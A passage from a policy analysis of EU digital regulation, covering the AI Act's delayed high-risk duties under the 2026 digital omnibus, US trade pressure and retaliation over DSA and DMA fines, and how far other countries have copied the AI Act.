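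This supports Bradford more than ECIPE's case against the digital rulebook, because she too blames barriers between European countries. The data also end before the EU adopted the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act, and the authors say the OECD indices capture those laws poorly. A deeper problem is that a law common to every EU country in the sample can't explain much of the difference between them, unless some enforce it far more strictly than others. The GDPR, for example, applies in Finland and Denmark, which use a lot of digital technology, and in Greece, which uses little.

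ECIPE may still be right about the AI Act. Its argument that fixed costs burden small companies more is plausible, and the GDPR studies show that EU digital laws can change company behavior on a large scale. But nobody has yet shown how much of Europe's lag is due to these laws.

### Combining strict rules with industrial policy

Balfour's colleague Csernatoni (*The EU’s AI Power Play*, 2025) wants the EU to keep strict rules and spend much more. She recommends public money that draws in private investors, a European set of chips, cloud services and software called EuroStack, and clearer rules for AI with both civilian and military uses. She argues that Europe's rules will look like bureaucratic overreach without the investment, but that if Europe gave up the rules, it would lose democratic oversight and its influence over standards elsewhere, and might still have no industry.

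Csernatoni's evidence is mostly about money. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. That gap would hold Europe back under almost any rules, but the figures don't explain why investors stay away. They may dislike Europe's fragmented market, as Csernatoni and Bradford think, or they may expect the rules to reduce their returns. Csernatoni partly concedes the second point, writing that Europe's reputation for stringent rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors. If so, regulation may cause some of the capital shortage that she blames instead.

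Her claim that America leads because of state-backed investment rather than looser rules is also only partly convincing. She is right that public money paid for much of the early work behind Silicon Valley, including the internet and GPS. But her main example of current American spending is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, which she describes as a private venture without direct public funding.

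*Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025) explains why it is so hard to agree on an industrial policy for the whole EU. Most public money for innovation comes from national budgets, and governments prefer to spend it on their own companies. France and Germany support joint projects in principle but protect their own firms, and smaller countries fear that larger ones will get the money. Balfour and Ülgen had said the EU must make these choices between industries and champions.

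Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, goes further and treats enforcement as a kind of industrial policy. He argues in *Europe's Tech Firms Need Regulation to Grow* that well-enforced rules could cancel out dominant companies' advantages and give challengers room to grow, while investment would help produce European challengers. This is more plausible for the DMA than for the AI Act. If Apple has to allow other app stores, competitors can reach customers they couldn't reach before, but a duty to document hiring software doesn't give them that kind of access.

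Even the DMA doesn't reserve that room for Europeans. Another American company or a Chinese one could take it, and either may have more capital than a European start-up. Testing von Thun's claim would require checking whether European companies gained more market share in the services the DMA opened up than in similar services it left alone. Without that comparison, he is right to claim only that it "could" happen.

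### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission began loosening its plans for AI before the omnibus. In early 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove what caused the damage. The omnibus then changed the AI Act itself. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, identifies the final law as Regulation 2026/1744, which the European Parliament approved on 16 June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

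Under the new dates in the Commission's timeline, companies have 16 more months for high-risk uses such as hiring, until December 2027, and 12 more for high-risk AI inside regulated products, until August 2028. (Perugini puts the second delay at 24 months, but the original date was August 2027.) The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding the ninth ban, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

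The official reason for the delay was that Europe was not ready, and Perugini finds good support for it. The Commission had asked for technical standards by April 2025, but by June 2026 it had formally recognised none. Governments had named few of the bodies meant to check products, and certification can take nine to 24 months. Industry and Washington had also pushed for a delay, but Perugini says it is impossible to tell from public sources how much influence they had. The delay hurts people such as job applicants and borrowers, who still have data protection and discrimination law but must wait longer for the AI Act's own safeguards.

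This is close to the pause that Draghi wanted, but it won't show whether he or Bradford was right, because the duties are only postponed. A company starting work on a hiring tool today will probably still be selling it in 2028, so it has to plan for the duties now. Draghi's supporters can blame the coming rules if European AI investment doesn't pick up before then, and Bradford can attribute any increase to other changes.

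Perugini argues more broadly that Europe will regulate AI credibly only once it produces enough AI to support its own testing. Until then, it will probably rely on methods developed elsewhere, mainly in the United States. The concern about testing is sound, but the claim that testing depends on domestic production is weaker. A country without a car industry can still crash-test imported cars if it pays for a laboratory and engineers. Testing AI also takes computing power and scarce specialists, so a domestic industry would help, but the EU could fund good testing long before it had a rival to the leading American models.

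### Europe's capacity at the end of 2026

Europe remains far behind, although many of the commonly cited figures are dated. Csernatoni reported in May 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft held nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had about 2%. Of the foundation models developed since 2017, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China, which leaves at most 12% for Europe and everyone else. Bradford thinks Europe has its best chance in the use of AI. Guinea and colleagues cite a Commission figure that 13.5% of EU companies used AI at the end of 2024. The share has probably risen since, but the target of 75% by 2030 is more than five times the 2024 figure.

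Europe plans to add computing power by building seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The news agency Xinhua attributed these figures to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), its report on the leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua also reported her saying that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The gigafactories would cost about 6% of that. They would make Europe less dependent on American cloud services but would still need advanced chips, most of which Europe buys abroad. Their location is also a political problem. Guinea and colleagues argue that data centres should be built where it is cheapest, but that each government would rather have a guaranteed share.

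Europe does make some things that others can't replace. Bradford's example was ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Barkin said that China had invested billions in its own semiconductor industry without finding a substitute. This gives Europe a kind of leverage that the AI Act can't, because the Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe, while ASML's customers need its machines. But the Dutch government, not the EU, licenses those exports, so using them in a European dispute would require agreement among national governments. Balfour says the need for such agreement is delaying everything else.

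## Do the EU's digital laws still shape conduct outside Europe?

In their May 2026 debate, Balfour asked Bradford whether regulation was "losing its edge" as countries turned economic ties into weapons. In *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford 2026), a set of edited remarks, Bradford says that Brussels can no longer pass digital laws without expecting a response from Washington. The Trump administration now responds to enforcement by threatening tariffs or the withdrawal of American security guarantees. She thinks this may be eroding Europe's regulatory sovereignty, its ability to write and enforce its own laws. Her original theory held that foreign governments could do little to resist the Brussels effect, and it largely did not account for such threats.

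Bradford counters that the dependence is mutual, because the American tech giants earn much of their revenue in the EU. That is a good reason to expect Google and Meta to stay in Europe and obey its laws. It gives the EU less leverage over the US government, which doesn't earn that revenue and can retaliate against Europeans who have nothing to do with technology. If Washington keeps a tariff on steel because of a rule about app stores, European steelmakers bear the cost. So a company that can't avoid European law can still lobby its own government to retaliate when the EU enforces it.

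### American pressure since the 2025 trade deal

The Turnberry deal of July 2025 set US tariffs on most European goods at 15% but left out steel and aluminium, which face 50%. Washington wanted the deal to cover the EU's digital rules as "non-tariff barriers" and the EU wanted them excluded, which helped delay the joint statement until August, according to Brussels Signal (2025), citing the Financial Times. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 21 August that the laws had stayed out of the talks. But in December Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the agreement contained language on not discriminating against American digital companies, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Both could be right, because a promise of fair treatment doesn't oblige the EU to change a law. But it lets Washington accuse the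 EU of breaking the deal whenever it fines an American company.

On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries with "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes. The American think tank ITIF (2026) quotes his complaint that such rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". This is wrong about the EU, where the Chinese company ByteDance is a gatekeeper under the DMA and the Commission opened a DSA inquiry into its app TikTok in 2024.

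Days later the Commission held back a competition fine against Google after Šefčovič questioned it. The Hill reported that Brussels was then waiting for the US to cut its car tariffs. The Commission went ahead with the fine later that week, and Trump threatened a case under Section 301, the part of the US Trade Act of 1974 that allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden American commerce.

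In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered a deal on steel and aluminium if the EU rolled back its tech rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). On 5 December the Commission fined Elon Musk's X in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. Greer's office then threatened to use "every tool" against European service companies such as DHL, Siemens and Spotify, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner closely associated with the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

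Washington and Brussels talked more about the EU's digital rules in the spring of 2026. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". Šefčovič told Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, that the EU couldn't give away anything in its legislation but was "ready to talk". Critics see the resulting "digital dialogue" as a privileged channel for lobbying against the rules, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). By the end of April, the dialogue had brought Europe no relief on steel.

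On 23 July the Commission fined Google again, this time under the DMA. US Trade Representative Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an immediate trade investigation into the EU's treatment of American companies. Corlin and Ruffino's *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (2026) reports that the Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed further talks but said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy". Their headline was premature, because the investigation was still missing from the trade representative's official list on 27 July, according to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026), and it does not appear to have opened since.

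Other American tariffs stem from disputes unrelated to the digital laws. The day before Trump's announcement, the White House had set new duties on dozens of trading partners, including the EU, over alleged forced labour. In November the trade representative completed Section 301 investigations of 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The resulting 15% tariff on the EU is still a proposal, open to public comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The Commission rejected the accusation of overproduction and told Washington to respect the agreed 15% ceiling, according to Gaveas's HuffPost Greece article *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026).

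The known American measures against the digital laws are the entry bans and a court application. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, which is asking the EU's General Court to annul its fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the department argues the Commission tried to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This harms Europe only if the judges agree. If they accepted a broad version of the argument, the damage could outlast any tariff, because all three digital laws apply to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. A Commission spokesperson called lawmaking the EU's "sovereign right" and said the case would change nothing in the tariff talks.

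The steel tariff is harder to classify because Washington imposed it for reasons other than the EU's digital laws, but has made easing those laws a condition for lowering it. European steelmakers may therefore already face a higher tariff because the EU has refused, though nobody can be sure that Washington would have lowered it otherwise.

Bradford argues that giving in to Washington has only taught it that bullying works. The record partly supports this. The EU accepted a lopsided trade deal in 2025 and agreed to talks in 2026, but the threats continued. However, the threats of September 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 each came within two weeks of a fine. Washington may be reacting to enforcement, in which case a firmer Europe would face more threats, at least for a while.

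### Has the pressure weakened enforcement?

The Commission has kept fining American companies. The largest recent decisions are:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500m |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200m |
| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95bn |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120m |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890m |

The Commission imposed two DMA fines totalling €700 million before Trump's August 2025 threat, and DSA and DMA fines totalling €1.01 billion after it. It has also continued to build cases. In April 2026, it issued preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 on its platforms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) reports further preliminary findings in July over features such as infinite scroll. Meta can answer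 these accusations, and the Commission has not yet made a final decision in either case.

The clearest delay caused by American pressure, the hesitation over Google in September 2025, lasted only days. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is much longer, but it can be explained separately by Europe's missing technical standards. The EU has not abandoned its rules in either case. It has not repealed the DSA or the DMA, and it fined Google in July 2026, only three months after Corlin and Tadeo reported that the EU was stressing cooperation rather than fines.

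Pressure could still have made the fines smaller. The July fine was about $1 billion, or roughly 0.3% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company Alphabet ($350 billion), while the DMA allows up to 10%. But regulators seldom start at the maximum, so a low fine is weak evidence that pressure reduced it. Pressure could also have affected the choice of charges. American officials call the DSA censorship, but the X decision was about transparency. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertising archive was inadequate, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. It may have chosen those charges because they were easier to prove or because they were less likely to anger Washington. If the threats also stopped the Commission from opening some investigations, that effect would be the hardest to detect.

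### What companies have changed

Companies change their behaviour under these laws, at least in Europe. TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising archive and avoided a fine, according to IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*. Even X, while fighting its fine, submitted a plan for complying with the DSA, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Neither case shows that users outside Europe gained anything, since a platform can run an archive for European advertisements alone.

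The AI Act has had less time to change anything. Its duties for hiring software and other high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027, so we can't conclude much from companies not having redesigned such products worldwide. General-purpose models are a better test, because their duties began in August 2025 and safeguards added in training are hard to confine to Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which is one way to meet those duties, but Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models keep a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks.

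Signing the code doesn't prove that the Act changed how these companies behave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks by May 2024, before the Act entered into force. The Act may have made it harder for them to drop those frameworks later, but that effect would be visible only if a company tried to drop one. Better evidence would be a practice that companies had avoided until the law required it, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

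Companies have also kept products out of Europe, though the best-known cases involve other laws. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would withhold its new AI features from the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Critics suspected a bargaining tactic, but whatever the motive, the episode shows that a software company can treat Europe separately. This is bad for the Brussels effect, which depends on companies finding separate treatment too costly.

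### Which governments have copied the AI Act

The most direct evidence comes from Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Bologa found that Peru had passed two AI laws resembling the EU's and was considering 17 more bills, and that only Canada and Brazil were also drafting similar frameworks. Analysts doubted that Peru had the means to enforce its laws. Bologa does not say how closely a law had to resemble the EU's to count as "similar", which matters because several countries borrowed only some European ideas.

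The two drafts were already in difficulty. Canada's bill, under discussion since 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's bill sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. The Senate approved it in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, but industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions by then. Bologa's findings describe the situation in about 2025, and legislation in these countries may have changed since.

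South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows only partly from the EU, using its language of risk and transparency but imposing lighter obligations. Developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. Officials mostly act once a product is on the market. The highest fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU's is at least €35 million. South Korea also combined its rules with tax breaks and research money for its own AI companies.

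Norway is adopting the AI Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it takes on most single-market law in return for access to the market, so its adoption is little evidence of the Act's appeal. Switzerland, which is not a member, chose targeted changes to existing laws while trying to stay compatible with the EU. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter approaches, such as sector-specific guidance or voluntary frameworks.

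Bologa reports several explanations for this. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo considers the Act too complicated to copy, because it combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. Companies must also pay for documentation and assessments before they sell anything. And many governments see more benefit than risk in AI, whereas almost all wanted to protect privacy. Bologa adds that a serious accident could change that, and the EU's law would then be ready as a template.

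Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, thinks a single exported standard suits AI badly. Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the EU's earlier digital successes dealt with harms lawmakers already understood, such as invasions of privacy. With AI, nobody yet knows which dangers will matter most or which rules will work. Governments therefore have good reason to try different approaches, watch each other's results and copy what succeeds, which political scientists call "experimentalist governance". Crum sees the AI Act as one such experiment, because much of it prescribes procedures and leaves the details for later.

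Crum's article predicts the Act's influence from the nature of the technology and the text of the law rather than measuring it. South Korea's selective borrowing fits the prediction, but it would also fit a weak Brussels effect. The two theories differ more clearly in what they predict about the EU's own rules. If governments are learning from each other, the EU should sometimes change its rules because another country's worked better. The 2026 delay isn't an example, since the official reason was that Europe wasn't ready.

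In a 2024 paper that Crum summarises, the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with the tools of product-safety law, which are too limited for the job. If other countries copied the Act, they would spread an approach that fails to meet its aim and might even help to undermine those rights.

A provider of hiring software can test its data, keep its logs and pass every required check, and the software may still treat an applicant unfairly. A toaster is about as safe for one person as for another, but whether hiring software discriminates depends on who the applicant is and how the employer uses the result. In the EU, the applicant can also turn to data protection and anti-discrimination law. In a country that copied the AI Act without those laws, the applicant would have much less to rely on, while the provider could point to a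 certificate. The danger is smaller in Brazil, which has a privacy law similar to the GDPR.

### Whether the European model attracts others

Balfour's claim that regulated, human-centred technology is attractive well beyond Europe looks weak if she meant that governments want their own AI Act. Few had tried to copy it by 2025, and some of those that borrowed its vocabulary left out its strictest duties. Compliance by companies doesn't support the claim either. X submitted its compliance plan while fighting its fine in court, which suggests Europe's market power rather than the appeal of its rules.

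Balfour's remark also covered the EU's older digital laws, which support it better. Crum notes that the GDPR influenced California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's, and Bologa says that other countries have also copied the DMA. Governments had a motive besides admiration for following the GDPR, because a country whose privacy law satisfies the Commission can receive personal data from the EU more easily, which is worth a lot to its companies. Copying the AI Act brings little comparable reward, since companies must meet its requirements in Europe whatever the law at home. This may partly explain why fewer governments have copied the AI Act, even if Europe's appeal has not declined.

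American pressure also makes the number of countries copying EU laws a poorer measure of those laws' appeal than it used to be. When Greer's office threatened European service companies in December 2025, it promised similar treatment for other countries that pursued an "EU-style strategy". According to ITIF, South Korea had already agreed, in a trade and investment deal with Washington, not to discriminate against American companies in its digital policy. South Korea passed its AI law before Trump returned to office, so his administration's pressure can't explain why the law left out the EU's checks before launch, but it could explain why a government that likes the DMA hasn't copied it since.
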